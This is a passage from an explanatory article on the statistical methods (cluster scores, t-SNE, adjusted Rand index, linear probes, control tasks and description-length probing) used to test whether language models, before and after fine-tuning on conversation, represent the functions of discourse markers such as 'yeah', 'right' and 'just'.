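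There are reasons to simply use a threshold. *Tutorial* (2023) reports that thresholded silhouette scores produced no false positives in simulated single-group data of the kind common in behavioural research, and that the gap statistic is not meant for overlapping groups. The evenly filled line shows that a threshold does not always prevent false positives, but it may well be adequate for roughly Gaussian clouds in several dimensions. However, no marker reaches 0.5 in the English results for LLaMA-3 with neighbouring utterances, so by this standard those results contain no evidence of clusters.

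### Different words and different uses of one word

Wang and colleagues also plotted their vectors in two dimensions, showing all 15 markers of a language together, each in its own colour. In the English plot for LLaMA-3, the colours overlap heavily before fine-tuning and have clearer borders afterwards. They also measured the distances between the markers' average vectors. After fine-tuning, the differences between markers became more pronounced in LLaMA-3 and Qwen-3 (a model of similar size from Alibaba), while GPT-2 and BERT changed less.

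These results concern whether the vectors for one word, such as "yeah", lie apart from those for another, such as "um". A model could put each word in its own cluster and still give every occurrence of "yeah" the same vector. Clear borders between words could even be evidence against a representation of function. If a model arranged its vectors by function, an acknowledging "yeah" would lie near an acknowledging "uh-huh" and far from a "yeah" that introduces an objection, so the colours would mix. Only the spread within a single colour is relevant to whether the model separates the uses of one word.

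The colours would overlap in the base model if similar text tends to follow different markers, because a causal model's final layer serves to predict the next token. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the base model has learned little about markers and gives them random values, but it computes each vector from fixed weights and starts from a different vector for each word. The role of the final layer would also help explain why BERT's borders were already quite clear before fine-tuning, which the researchers found puzzling. BERT's final layer predicts the word at its own position, which favours keeping the vectors of different words apart.

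They made the plots with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbours together. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out how it works. From the distances dᵢⱼ between the original vectors, t-SNE computes how strongly point i counts point j as a neighbour:

P(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all points except i. The method sets the scale σᵢ separately for each point, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It averages P(j | i) and P(i | j), then moves the points in the plane until a second set of similarities, proportional to 1/(1 + distance²) in the plot, matches these averages as closely as possible.

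Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. The four points with private dimensions differ from the original four in exactly this way, so t-SNE has the same possible plots for both sets, although one scores 0.47 and the other 0.14. Bergam and colleagues prove more generally that, for any data set divided into clusters, another data set allows exactly the same plots but has a silhouette score that is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original. A plot can therefore show two perfectly separated clusters even when the groups hardly differ in the data. When the researchers applied PCA first, as analysts often do, the plots no longer matched exactly, but data with very different scores still produced similar plots.

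t-SNE can also hide groups. In one experiment, Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, and the plot showed two clusters. They then added a single point at the mean of the data, which became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, found real data sets with strong cluster structure that t-SNE failed to display, and adjusting the settings didn't help.

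A t-SNE plot shows roughly which points are neighbours, and earlier proofs guarantee that round clusters will appear as clusters if they are far enough apart. The clearer borders after fine-tuning are therefore a reasonable hint that more of each vector's nearest neighbours are now occurrences of the same word. A researcher could check this by counting those neighbours in the original space. The width of the gaps in the plots can't show how far apart the words are.

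### The scores marker by marker

Wang and colleagues clustered each marker separately, so their silhouette scores do apply to the uses of a single word. The table gives their English results for LLaMA-3 when the model also received the utterances just before and after the one containing the marker. They had reduced the vectors to 100 dimensions. The second column gives each marker's share of all backchannels and fillers in the English data.

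| Marker | Share | Score, base | Score, fine-tuned | Best k, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uh | 24.6% | 0.114 | 0.097 | 2 |
| yeah | 17.4% | 0.205 | 0.387 | 2 |
| uh-huh | 13.5% | 0.191 | 0.431 | 2 |
| well | 7.2% | 0.216 | 0.349 | 2 |
| right | 6.7% | 0.206 | 0.496 | 2 |
| oh | 5.8% | 0.206 | 0.279 | 2 |
| um | 5.5% | 0.127 | 0.149 | 2 |
| okay | 3.8% | 0.203 | 0.391 | 2 |
| no | 2.6% | 0.229 | 0.363 | 2 |
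| yes | 1.9% | 0.191 | 0.358 | 2 |
| so | 1.1% | 0.142 | 0.477 | 2 |
| oh yeah | 0.9% | 0.192 | 0.141 | 4 |
| huh | 0.7% | 0.184 | 0.161 | 2 |
| mmhmm | 0.7% | 0.230 | 0.247 | 3 |
| of course | 0.6% | 0.091 | 0.102 | 2 |

The score rose for 12 of the 15 markers, but by very different amounts. "Right" went from 0.206 to 0.496 and "so" from 0.142 to 0.477, while "uh", the most common marker, fell from 0.114 to 0.097 and "um" barely changed. These two, the main hesitation fillers, make up 30% of all marker occurrences, and there is little sign that their vectors formed tighter clusters. The average still rises, from about 0.17 to 0.29, when each marker is weighted by how often it occurs instead of equally, because "yeah" and "uh-huh" are common and both rose a lot.

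The cluster counts give less support to the idea that the model separates several functions. In base LLaMA-3, the best k was 2, the lowest value the search allowed, for all 15 markers. After fine-tuning, it was still 2 for 13 of them. Wang and colleagues expected fine-tuning to raise k where it had been small and lower it where it had been large. That would mean a rise for every marker in LLaMA-3, but k rose only for "mmhmm" and "oh yeah", and the silhouette score for "oh yeah" fell. Fine-tuned Qwen-3 did slightly better in the same setting, with a best k of 3 for six markers and 2 for the other nine.

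The model may distinguish more than two uses even when the best k is 2. In the simulated networks of *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (2025), the silhouette score often peaked at too few clusters when their sizes were unequal (2 when there were really 3), because merging two small clusters raised the score. A marker's functions usually differ in frequency, as the Switchboard counts for "yeah" show.

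For Qwen-3, even the direction of the change depends on how the researchers prepared the vectors. They reduced the number of dimensions to save computation but also report scores for the full 4,096. The table below gives the average scores over 15 markers for the conditions in which the model had context beyond the utterance itself.

| Language and context | Full space, base → fine-tuned | 100 dimensions, base → fine-tuned |
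|---|---|---|
| English, neighbouring utterances | 0.304 → 0.247 | 0.155 → 0.276 |
| English, all earlier utterances | 0.311 → 0.304 | 0.176 → 0.289 |
| Japanese, neighbouring utterances | 0.345 → 0.261 | 0.152 → 0.260 |
| Japanese, all earlier utterances | 0.249 → 0.183 | 0.169 → 0.178 |

In all four rows, the average falls in the full space and rises in the reduced one. The pattern is milder for GPT-2 on English with next-token fine-tuning and neighbouring utterances, where the full-space average stays at 0.42 while the reduced-space average rises from 0.148 to 0.306.

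One possible reason is that the researchers standardised the vectors before applying PCA, which gives every coordinate the same variance. If a few coordinates with very large values dominated the distances in the full space, standardising would remove most of their influence. PCA then drops the directions with the least variance. It isn't clear which version is better, since the directions with the most variance need not be the ones the model uses. *Guided projections for analysing the structure of high-dimensional data* (2017) warns that some measures of cluster quality give better scores to spaces with fewer dimensions even where the groups are less well separated. LLaMA-3's English average rose in both versions, from 0.177 to 0.218 in the full space and from 0.182 to 0.295 in the reduced one. The evidence that fine-tuning tightened the clusters is stronger for LLaMA-3 than for Qwen-3.

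### What the clusters could be following

Even if the clusters for "right" are real and fine-tuning made them more distinct, they may not correspond to pragmatic functions. Wang and colleagues infer that they do, but did not compare any of the clusters with function labels.

One of their own results fits poorly with the inference. For the fine-tuned LLaMA-3 on English, the average score was 0.575 when the model received only the utterance containing the marker, and 0.295 when it also received the neighbouring ones. If the clusters were functions, context should help, because an acknowledging "yeah" differs from an agreeing one largely in what the other speaker has just said. The researchers suggest that context adds information from the surrounding words, which dilutes the marker's own representation. Another possibility is that short inputs repeat. A causal model gives exactly the same vector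 to two occurrences of "yeah" if the text before them is identical, which will often happen when there is little of it. Repeated openings would then form tight clusters whatever the speakers were doing.

Several other properties could produce a two-way split. Nobody has tested any of them on these vectors.

While preparing the data, Wang and colleagues noticed that ambiguous words such as "well" and "right", when used as markers, usually come first in the utterance or next to another marker, as in "okay, right". Two clusters for "right" might therefore reflect those two positions rather than different functions. Position is related to function but doesn't determine it, since a "right" at the start of a turn can acknowledge, agree or introduce a new topic.

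The text had tags around each marker and a tag for each speaker. Every conversation had two speakers, so two clusters could be the first speaker's uses and the second speaker's. The base model had never been trained on these tags, so part of the difference between the two models may be that the fine-tuned model had learned to process them.

The English data combines Switchboard with the Map Task corpus. Fine-tuning on both can lead a model to distinguish them, since they differ in vocabulary and in what is likely to come next. The vectors for a marker that is common in both could therefore form separate clusters according to the source of the recording.

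Training makes a final-layer vector reflect which token is likely to come next. After "oh", that token may be the closing tag or the beginning of "yeah", because "oh yeah" counts as a marker of its own. The vectors for "oh" could form separate clusters depending on which of these the model predicts.

Contreras's study of khipus shows how easily this can happen. Contreras found three clusters that scored 0.82 in a two-dimensional embedding made with UMAP, a relative of t-SNE, but only 0.06 in the original 27 features. An earlier version of the paper had interpreted the clusters as types of khipu. Contreras then tried to predict each khipu's cluster using only how completely its cataloguers had filled in the record. A decision tree with two levels of questions was right 91% of the time, against 72% for always guessing the largest cluster. The clusters mostly reflected whether and how the cataloguers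 had recorded the direction of the cords' twist.

A researcher could run the same check on word vectors with little effort, by trying to predict the cluster of each "right" from the speaker tag, the corpus, the position in the turn and the following token. If these features predicted the cluster almost perfectly, function could explain little more about the clusters.

### Scoring clusters against human labels

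The direct test is to compare the clusters with human labels for the same occurrences. Suppose that annotators have labelled 60 occurrences of "yeah" as acknowledging and 40 as agreeing, and that k-means has sorted these occurrences into two clusters.

| | Acknowledging | Agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 50 | 10 |
| Cluster 2 | 10 | 30 |

The adjusted Rand index scores the agreement by looking at pairs. There are 4,950 possible pairs of occurrences, and 1,750 of them have both the same cluster and the same label. Random assignment with the same cluster sizes would give about 1,314 such pairs, and perfect agreement would give 2,550. The index is the share of the possible improvement over chance:

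(1,750 − 1,314) / (2,550 − 1,314) ≈ 0.35

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. If the clusters had instead separated the two speakers, each of whom said 30 acknowledging and 20 agreeing "yeah"s, the index would be about −0.01. The silhouette score could be equally high in both cases because it doesn't use the labels. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* explains that the adjusted Rand index compares the clusters with the truth, while the silhouette score reflects what an experimenter who didn't know the truth would conclude.

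Mutual information asks how much knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the label:

I = Σ p(c, f) log₂ [p(c, f) / (p(c) p(f))]

Here p(c, f) is the share of all occurrences that are in cluster c and have function f, and p(c) and p(f) are the overall shares of that cluster and that function. In the first example, the mutual information is 0.26 bits, out of the 0.97 bits needed to specify the label completely. In the example with the two speakers, it is zero. Mutual information tends to rise with the number of clusters even when they are meaningless, so a comparison between models with different values of k needs a correction for chance. To test the rival explanations, a researcher can calculate it separately for occurrences in the same position, or with the same next token, and see whether the clusters still carry information about function.

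Researchers should calculate whichever measure they choose separately for each marker, using conversations that weren't in the fine-tuning data. Pooling the markers would raise the scores of clusters that merely separate "uh-huh" from "um". Both Switchboard and the Map Task corpus already have dialogue-act labels, which describe what each utterance does, so a first comparison would not require new annotation. These labels are imperfect, since trained raters disagree over "yeah", and a model's clusters are unlikely to match one annotator much better than a second annotator would.

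Low agreement would be harder to interpret than high agreement. K-means groups vectors to keep the distances within clusters small, and the function of "yeah" may account for little of the variation among its vectors compared with topic, speaker and position. The clusters could then miss the function entirely, even if a method trained on the labels could recover it from the same vectors. A score of 0.097 for "uh" therefore does not prove that the fine-tuned model treats all its uses alike.

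## Probes trained on labelled pragmatic functions

A probe trained on labelled occurrences of "yeah" could pick up a distinction that k-means misses. But its accuracy is only as meaningful as the labels, and it can be high for reasons that have little to do with pragmatic function.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results to get a score for each label, and turns the scores into probabilities:

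P(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the hidden state, A is a matrix with one row of weights per label, and b adds a constant to each label's score. Softmax converts the scores to probabilities, just as it does for a language model's vocabulary. Training adjusts only A and b to make the correct labels more probable. With two labels, the probe divides the space of hidden states with a flat boundary. In the made-up model with the states (3, 1) and (3, −1), the probe would put this boundary where the second number is zero.

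A probe's accuracy on its training examples means little, because a flat boundary in the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-3 8B's hidden states can almost always split a few hundred vectors correctly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on held-out examples. These should come from different conversations than the probe's training examples, because two "yeah"s from one call share their speakers and topic. Preferably, those conversations were not in the fine-tuning data either.

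Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a probe score of 87.8 would be high or low, which depends on what it is compared with. Always guessing the most common label gives a minimum, and agreement between human annotators gives a rough maximum. Some researchers also run the same probe on a model with random weights, and have found that it can recover a good deal of information even from that model's vectors.

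If the probe beats always guessing the most common label by more than sampling error, the vectors vary with the label in a way that a linear rule can detect in new examples. The rule may still rely on something that merely accompanies the function, and the model may never use the information. Low accuracy is harder to interpret. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, warn against concluding from it that the model does not encode a property, since the probe may not be expressive enough to detect it.

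### Labels for "just" and "look"

Sheffield and colleagues assembled two sets of sentences containing "just". For the first, a graduate linguist wrote 90 sentences, 15 for each of six senses, and made sure that each sentence allowed only one reading. In "The lights in this place just turn on and off", for instance, "just" conveys that the speaker has no explanation. In "My brother just flew in to town", it means "recently". One of the six senses, the adjective in "a just and fair sovereign", served as a control.

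The second set has 149 sentences from film subtitles. Eight graduate students trained in the semantics of particles labelled them, and where they disagreed, the researchers took into account the labels of two senior specialists. The exclusive sense ("nothing else") accounted for 60 sentences, and the sense speakers use when declining to elaborate, as in "Fido is just a dog", for only 12. The researchers kept sentences with one strong primary reading, so the set represents the clearer uses of "just".

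*The Impact of Synthetic Data Augmentation on Discourse-Pragmatic Function Classification* (Sorahi, Tang and Kazemian, 2026) used 410 occurrences of "look" from the British National Corpus. Two experts sorted them by function into 287 attention signals ("look, this matters"), 71 directives ("look!"), 34 discourse markers ("look, I don't agree") and 18 interjections ("oh, look!"). They discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed.

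A consensus label doesn't show how much the annotators disagreed, and their disagreement over words like "yeah" limits what a probe's accuracy can show. If a fifth of the test labels were wrong, a probe that identified the true function every time would score only 80%. Another probe could score higher by reproducing the annotators' habits, such as marking every "yeah" after a long turn as agreement.

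### Asking a model and probing it

Sheffield and colleagues prompted each model rather than training a probe. They gave it definitions and examples of the six senses, asked which one a sentence contained, and took the label with the highest probability as its answer. Li and Carenini (2025) tested newer models on the same sentences in *BeDiscovER*, a benchmark of discourse understanding. The table shows accuracies with definitions and examples in the prompt.

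| Model | Constructed sentences | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| Mistral 7B | about 69% | about 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 75% | about 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.8% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning effort | 65.6% | 63.4% |

Li and Carenini read the figures for Mistral and Llama off a chart by Sheffield and colleagues that covers only the four senses hardest to tell apart, so the comparison is rough. On the subtitles, the older models did worse than a rule that always answers "exclusive". Adding the two preceding lines of dialogue lowered accuracy by another five points on average, though it helped Llama 3.3 70B. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, beat the rule by about 20 points. GPT-5-mini was a small model even in 2025, so its score doesn't show the limits of current systems.

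These results show how well a model can apply linguists' categories when the prompt explains them, and accuracy depends heavily on the explanation. Li and Carenini also tested 294 sentences with "otherwise". GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 35.5% when the prompt gave only the names of the functions to 43.9% with definitions and 71.8% with definitions and examples, although its weights didn't change. A probe gets the categories from its training labels, so it doesn't require the language model to have learned linguists' names for them.

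A model can also answer correctly when the hidden state at the word holds little information about the word's sense. A causal model has processed all of "My brother just flew in to town" before it answers a question about the sentence, but its hidden state at "just" depends only on "My brother just" and any earlier text. A probe of that state could therefore fail on sentences the model labels correctly.

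Sheffield and colleagues also ran a test that did not use the category names. They showed models pairs of the constructed sentences and asked whether "just" had the same use in both. All but the smallest model were more likely to answer "yes" for pairs with the same sense. Most of this difference came from the adjective, with some from the "recently" sense, and the models largely failed to distinguish the four difficult senses from one another. They did not have this difficulty with "bat" and "bank". The researchers note, however, that asking models questions about language has been found to underestimate what they can do.

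### A probe that scores below the baseline

Sorahi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the function of "look" from the hidden states of RoBERTa, a bidirectional model similar to BERT. They kept RoBERTa frozen and averaged its final-layer hidden states over each sentence. Over five random splits of the data, the probe was right 66.8% of the time, less than the 70% it would have scored by always answering "attention signal".

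The vectors nevertheless contained some relevant information. The probe's AUC, averaged over the labels, was 0.726, where uninformative scores would give 0.5. AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random example with a given label than to a random example without it. The probe ranked examples better than chance but often put the cut-off in the wrong place, which is a common problem when one label dominates.

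Llama 3.1 then wrote additional training examples until each of the three rarer functions also had 287. With the best mix of these, accuracy rose to 74.8%, while the AUC slipped to 0.718. RoBERTa's weights never changed, so its vectors for the test sentences were the same before and after this eight-point gain. Accuracy therefore depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the language model. Comparing a base model with a fine-tuned one requires the same labelled examples and probe settings for both.

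Averaging hidden states over the sentence is also a problem, because the vector for "oh, look!" includes the hidden state at "oh", and the probe could recognise interjections from that word. A probe of the hidden state at "look" alone would come closer to measuring how the model represents "look".

In 2024, an earlier study of feedback by Livia Qian and Gabriel Skantze instead applied contrastive learning to BERT and two speech models, HuBERT and Whisper. According to Wang and colleagues, this technique takes real utterances with a backchannel and makes copies in which a random backchannel replaces the original. Training then moves the real examples closer together, using the altered ones as a contrast. The resulting vectors carried information about the functions of feedback. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build such vectors, but contrastive training directly rewards distinguishing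 suitable from unsuitable feedback, whereas next-token fine-tuning does so only where the distinction helps to predict the text.

### Dialogue acts before and after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues ran one supervised probing experiment because they worried that fine-tuning might have damaged the models' general grasp of language. They trained linear probes to predict the dialogue acts of utterances in the Map Task corpus.

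| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.0% | 58.5% | −0.5 |
| GPT-2 | 56.6% | 55.7% | −0.9 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 45.4% | 51.2% | +5.8 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 45.3% | 42.9% | −2.4 |

They concluded that fine-tuning had done little harm and might have helped a little, which is a fair reading for their purpose. The results are mixed as evidence about pragmatic function, because the English silhouette scores in the reduced space rose in all four models, but dialogue acts became easier to read in only one.

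The probe and the clusters concern different things, so they don't contradict each other. A dialogue act is a label for a whole utterance. In one Map Task exchange, a speaker hears that the other has no stone circle and says "okay do you have a stone circle on the map at all". The utterance is a question, but its "okay" acknowledges the previous answer. A model might represent that "okay" better after fine-tuning without getting better at recognising questions. The existing labels could still help with markers, because when "okay" or "uh-huh" is the entire utterance, its dialogue act is also the marker's function. A researcher could score the probe on those utterances alone.

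Some of the changes are also too small to interpret. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, warn that a difference of about half a point may be no difference at all. They check such comparisons with McNemar's test, which looks only at the examples that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are n₁ examples of one kind and n₂ of the other, the statistic is

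(n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose there were 1,000 test utterances. BERT's loss of half a point would be a net change of five, perhaps 55 against 50, which gives 0.24. LLaMA-3's gain would be a net change of 58, perhaps 200 against 142, which gives 9.8. Under those assumptions, only the second would be significant.

Even a significant gain might come from the probe's training, which lasted five epochs with BERT and GPT-2 but only three with LLaMA-3 and Qwen-3, the two models with the lower scores. A probe that hasn't finished learning is sensitive to the length of the vectors. In a step of plain gradient descent, the probe's scores for an example change in proportion to the squared length of its vector. If fine-tuning made LLaMA-3's vectors 1.5 times as long, the scores would initially change 2.25 times as fast, and accuracy after three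 epochs could rise even if the vectors separated dialogue acts no better than before.

Wang and colleagues report no majority baseline for this task, so it's unclear how much of the 45% or 59% required information from the vectors. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating probes with several random seeds and data splits and reporting results by layer. LLaMA-3's gain is a promising result from one model out of four, and with those additions it could become real evidence that fine-tuning made something about dialogue acts easier to read.

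### When the word gives the answer away

Some markers strongly favour one function, which would create another problem for a probe trained on the markers themselves. Suppose annotators have labelled 100 occurrences of "uh-huh" and 100 of "yeah".

| Word | Acknowledging | Agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| uh-huh | 95 | 5 |
| yeah | 40 | 60 |

A probe given only the word can label every "uh-huh" as "acknowledging" and every "yeah" as "agreeing", and be right in 155 of 200 cases (77.5%). The usual baseline, which always predicts the most common label, "acknowledging", is right 67.5% of the time. The probe therefore beats the baseline by ten percentage points without any information about the context.

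Fine-tuning could raise a probe's accuracy through this shortcut alone. Suppose the base model's vectors let a probe identify the word correctly only 80% of the time, and the errors are unrelated to function. The probe then does best by always predicting "acknowledging", which is correct 67.5% of the time. If fine-tuning makes the two words perfectly distinguishable, accuracy rises to 77.5%, even though the model has learned nothing new about either word's function. This may have happened in LLaMA-3 and Qwen-3, where the vectors of different markers did move further apart.

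A fair test scores the probe only on "yeah", where knowing the word doesn't help and always answering "agreeing" gets 60%. An overall accuracy of 80% could be the average of 95% on "uh-huh" and 65% on "yeah", and the score on "yeah" would then be only five points above that baseline. With 100 test examples of "yeah", the standard error is also about five points, so the result could easily be luck. With 1,000 examples, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, and the same 65% would be convincing.

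### Whether the probe learns the task itself

A flexible enough probe can learn almost any labelling of words, so high accuracy may reflect the probe's capacity more than the model's representation. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. They defined the probe's selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

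A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, got 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units lowered its accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% but barely lowered it on the real ones.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between representations. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe used this information. A comparison between a base model and a fine-tuned one could reverse in the same way.

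The original control task works badly for markers because it relies on a large vocabulary. With only "uh-huh" and "yeah", a probe that recognises the word can perfectly learn two different random labels. The word-only probe from the example would then have a selectivity of 77.5 − 100 = −22.5. If the task were restricted to "yeah", every occurrence would get the same random label, so the control would not test anything.

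In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting method reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. That result would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. A representation that identifies each word already supplies much of what the task requires.

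Shuffling the real labels among occurrences of the same word is a better control for markers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for position. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed, and patches from early positions succeed more often. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes had a higher AUC in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so they were detecting more than position.

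For "yeah", this control removes the advantage of knowing the word, but the probe might still rely on the topic, the word's position in the turn or the predicted next token. A researcher could shuffle labels only among instances of "yeah" that share all of these cues, but the groups would soon become very small. People also use some of these cues to recognise function, so controlling for all of them could remove the information the probe was meant to find.

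### Accuracy and effort

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needed far more examples or a much more complicated rule. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring this effort alongside accuracy. Their measure is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver when both already have the hidden states.

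In the version that is easier to carry out, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block uses a code that treats all labels as equally likely. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block, and they repeat this until no labels are left. If the first block has t₁ labels and there are K possible labels, the total length is

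L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ Pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their hidden states)

where Pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. Confident, correct predictions cost few bits, so a distinction that the probe picks up early gives a short code.

Suppose 100 uses of "yeah", each with one of two functions, are split into blocks of 10, 30 and 60. The labels in the first block take 10 bits to encode. If the probe on the base model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 in the second block and 0.8 in the third, those blocks take 22.1 and 19.3 bits, and the total is 51.4. If the probe on the fine-tuned model gives it a probability of 0.8 in both blocks, the second takes only 9.7 bits, and the total is 39.0. The two probes end up equally good, but the fine-tuned model's vectors made the distinction easier to learn.

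In Voita and Titov's experiments on ELMo's first contextual layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real parts of speech and 91.9% on random tags. The code lengths differed much more clearly, at 96 and 515 kilobits. Code length was also more stable than accuracy when they changed the probe's settings. That stability would be useful in a comparison like Wang and colleagues', where the number of training epochs may have influenced the result.

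A short code doesn't guarantee that the probe has learned pragmatic function. A probe can easily learn to label "uh-huh" as acknowledgement and "yeah" as agreement, and this word-identity shortcut shortens the code just as it raises accuracy. Tests that use description length should therefore be restricted to a single word in the same way. Even then, they can't distinguish function from a correlated property that is equally easy to read.

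### Information that is already in the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make a more basic objection. A model computes its hidden states from the text, and processing can lose information about a label but never add any. If T is the label, R the hidden state and S the text from which the model computed it, then

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

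where I is mutual information. They add a mild assumption, that different inputs almost never give exactly the same vector. Someone with unlimited computing power could then work back from the vector to the text, so the two contain the same information. For a causal model's state at "yeah", the text in question is everything up to and including that "yeah".

The argument applies to both the base model and the fine-tuned one. If each model gives different inputs different vectors, both hold all the information about function that the preceding text provides, so fine-tuning cannot have added any. An increase in a probe's accuracy would mean that the information had become easier for that kind of probe to extract.

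Pimentel and colleagues also reject the advice to prefer simple probes. A probe's loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so a researcher measuring information should use the best probe available. In their view, it does not matter whether the probe "learned the task" or found structure in the representation.

They compare the hidden state with a reduced version that keeps only the word's identity, and call the extra information in the full state the gain. In the example with 200 markers, specifying the function takes 0.91 bits on average. Knowing the word supplies 0.28 of these, so context can add at most 0.63 bits. For parts of speech, their estimates for BERT exceeded the word-only control in just five of eleven languages, mainly because most words are not very ambiguous. Context should have more to add for markers such as "yeah".

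The gain handles the word-identity shortcut much as scoring each word separately does. Belinkov, citing *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), reports that control tasks and these control functions are almost equivalent in theory and in experiments. Neither measures how easily a model's later layers could access the information.

Ease of extraction can change a great deal while the information stays the same. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) at an acknowledging "yeah" and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) at an agreeing one. Whether the two signs match fully determines the function, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right. Now suppose fine-tuning adds a third number, the product of the first two. It is 1 for every acknowledging "yeah" and −1 for every agreeing one, so a linear probe can get all four right. The third number adds no information,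 but it would let a later layer that could only take weighted sums tell the functions apart.

This is a good reason to keep using simple probes for comparisons before and after fine-tuning, but how simple they should be is still an open question. Pimentel and colleagues call for a more formal definition of ease of extraction. Linear accuracy and description length are both candidates, but they can rank two models differently. The layers above the hidden state are not linear probes, so they may easily compute a distinction that a linear probe misses. They may also not use the direction in which a linear probe readily finds a distinction.

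## Whether training on conversation adds information or changes its use

Suppose a fine-tuned model handles "yeah" better than its base model did, for example by predicting a fitting next turn more often or explaining more accurately what the speaker meant. Fine-tuning could have added information about the word's function that the base model's hidden states lacked, or made existing information easier to decode. It could also have kept the hidden states at "yeah" the same and changed the readout, so that later computation uses a distinction it didn't use before.

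Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that fine-tuning can hardly ever create such information in the strict sense. In practice, "created" has to mean something weaker, for instance that a linear probe beats the baseline at some layer of the fine-tuned model but at no layer of the base model. Whether fine-tuning has created information or made it easier to decode then depends on how powerful a probe the researcher allows. A change of readout is easier to distinguish from either.

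### Old probes on new models

Researchers usually train one probe on the base model and another on the fine-tuned one, as Wang and colleagues did for dialogue acts. With almost no extra work, they can also apply the base model's probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model's hidden states for the same held-out conversations. The table uses invented percentages to show what to expect for two equally common functions of "yeah".

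| What fine-tuning did | Old probe, base model | Old probe, fine-tuned model | New probe, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created information | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Made it easier to decode | 65% | 65–90% | 90% |
| Moved it to another direction | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Changed only the readout | 90% | 90% | 90% |

When fine-tuning makes information easier to decode, the old probe's accuracy also rises if the vectors have spread out along the direction that probe already uses. If the distinction appears along a new direction, only a new probe scores higher.

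When fine-tuning moves information to another direction, the old probe can miss it. Suppose the state for "yeah" is (3, 1) when it acknowledges and (3, −1) when it agrees, and fine-tuning swaps the two coordinates, giving (1, 3) and (−1, 3). The old probe checks the sign of the second number, so it now labels every "yeah" as acknowledging and is right half the time. A new probe trained on the swapped states is always right. If the readout's coordinates are swapped too, the model's output doesn't change.

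A shift can also break the old probe. Adding 4 to the second number gives (3, 5) and (3, 3), and the probe again gives every "yeah" the same label. Subtracting each model's average vector before probing corrects for the shift but not for the swap.

If fine-tuning changes only how the model uses the hidden state, all three probe scores stay the same, so the researcher also has to measure the model's output on the same conversations. If the output now differs between acknowledging and agreeing uses but the probe scores have not changed, the change is in a part of the model after the probed hidden state.

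The hidden state at the end of a turn is part of the readout for the state at "yeah", but it is also a representation that a researcher can probe. If fine-tuning changes what the end-of-turn token draws from "yeah", someone probing at "yeah" will correctly report a new readout, and someone probing at the end of the turn may correctly report that the word's function has become easier to decode there.

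### Conversational words and conversational structure

In *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020) probed models trained on DailyDialog, a set of about 16,000 conversations from a website for learners of English. They trained small models, with about 14 million weights, on DailyDialog alone, and large ones, with about 70 million, on Wikipedia articles before fine-tuning them on DailyDialog. Each size came in three designs: a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time; a recurrent network with attention; and a transformer, the design that GPT-2 and LLaMA-3 also use. In every model, an encoder turned the conversation so far into vectors, and a decoder generated the next utterance from them.

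The researchers froze the encoders and trained small non-linear probes on eight tasks. The probes had to identify the kind of answer a question calls for, contradictions between turns, dialogue acts, a user's intent (in two data sets), the referent of a pronoun, sentiment, and the topic of the conversation.

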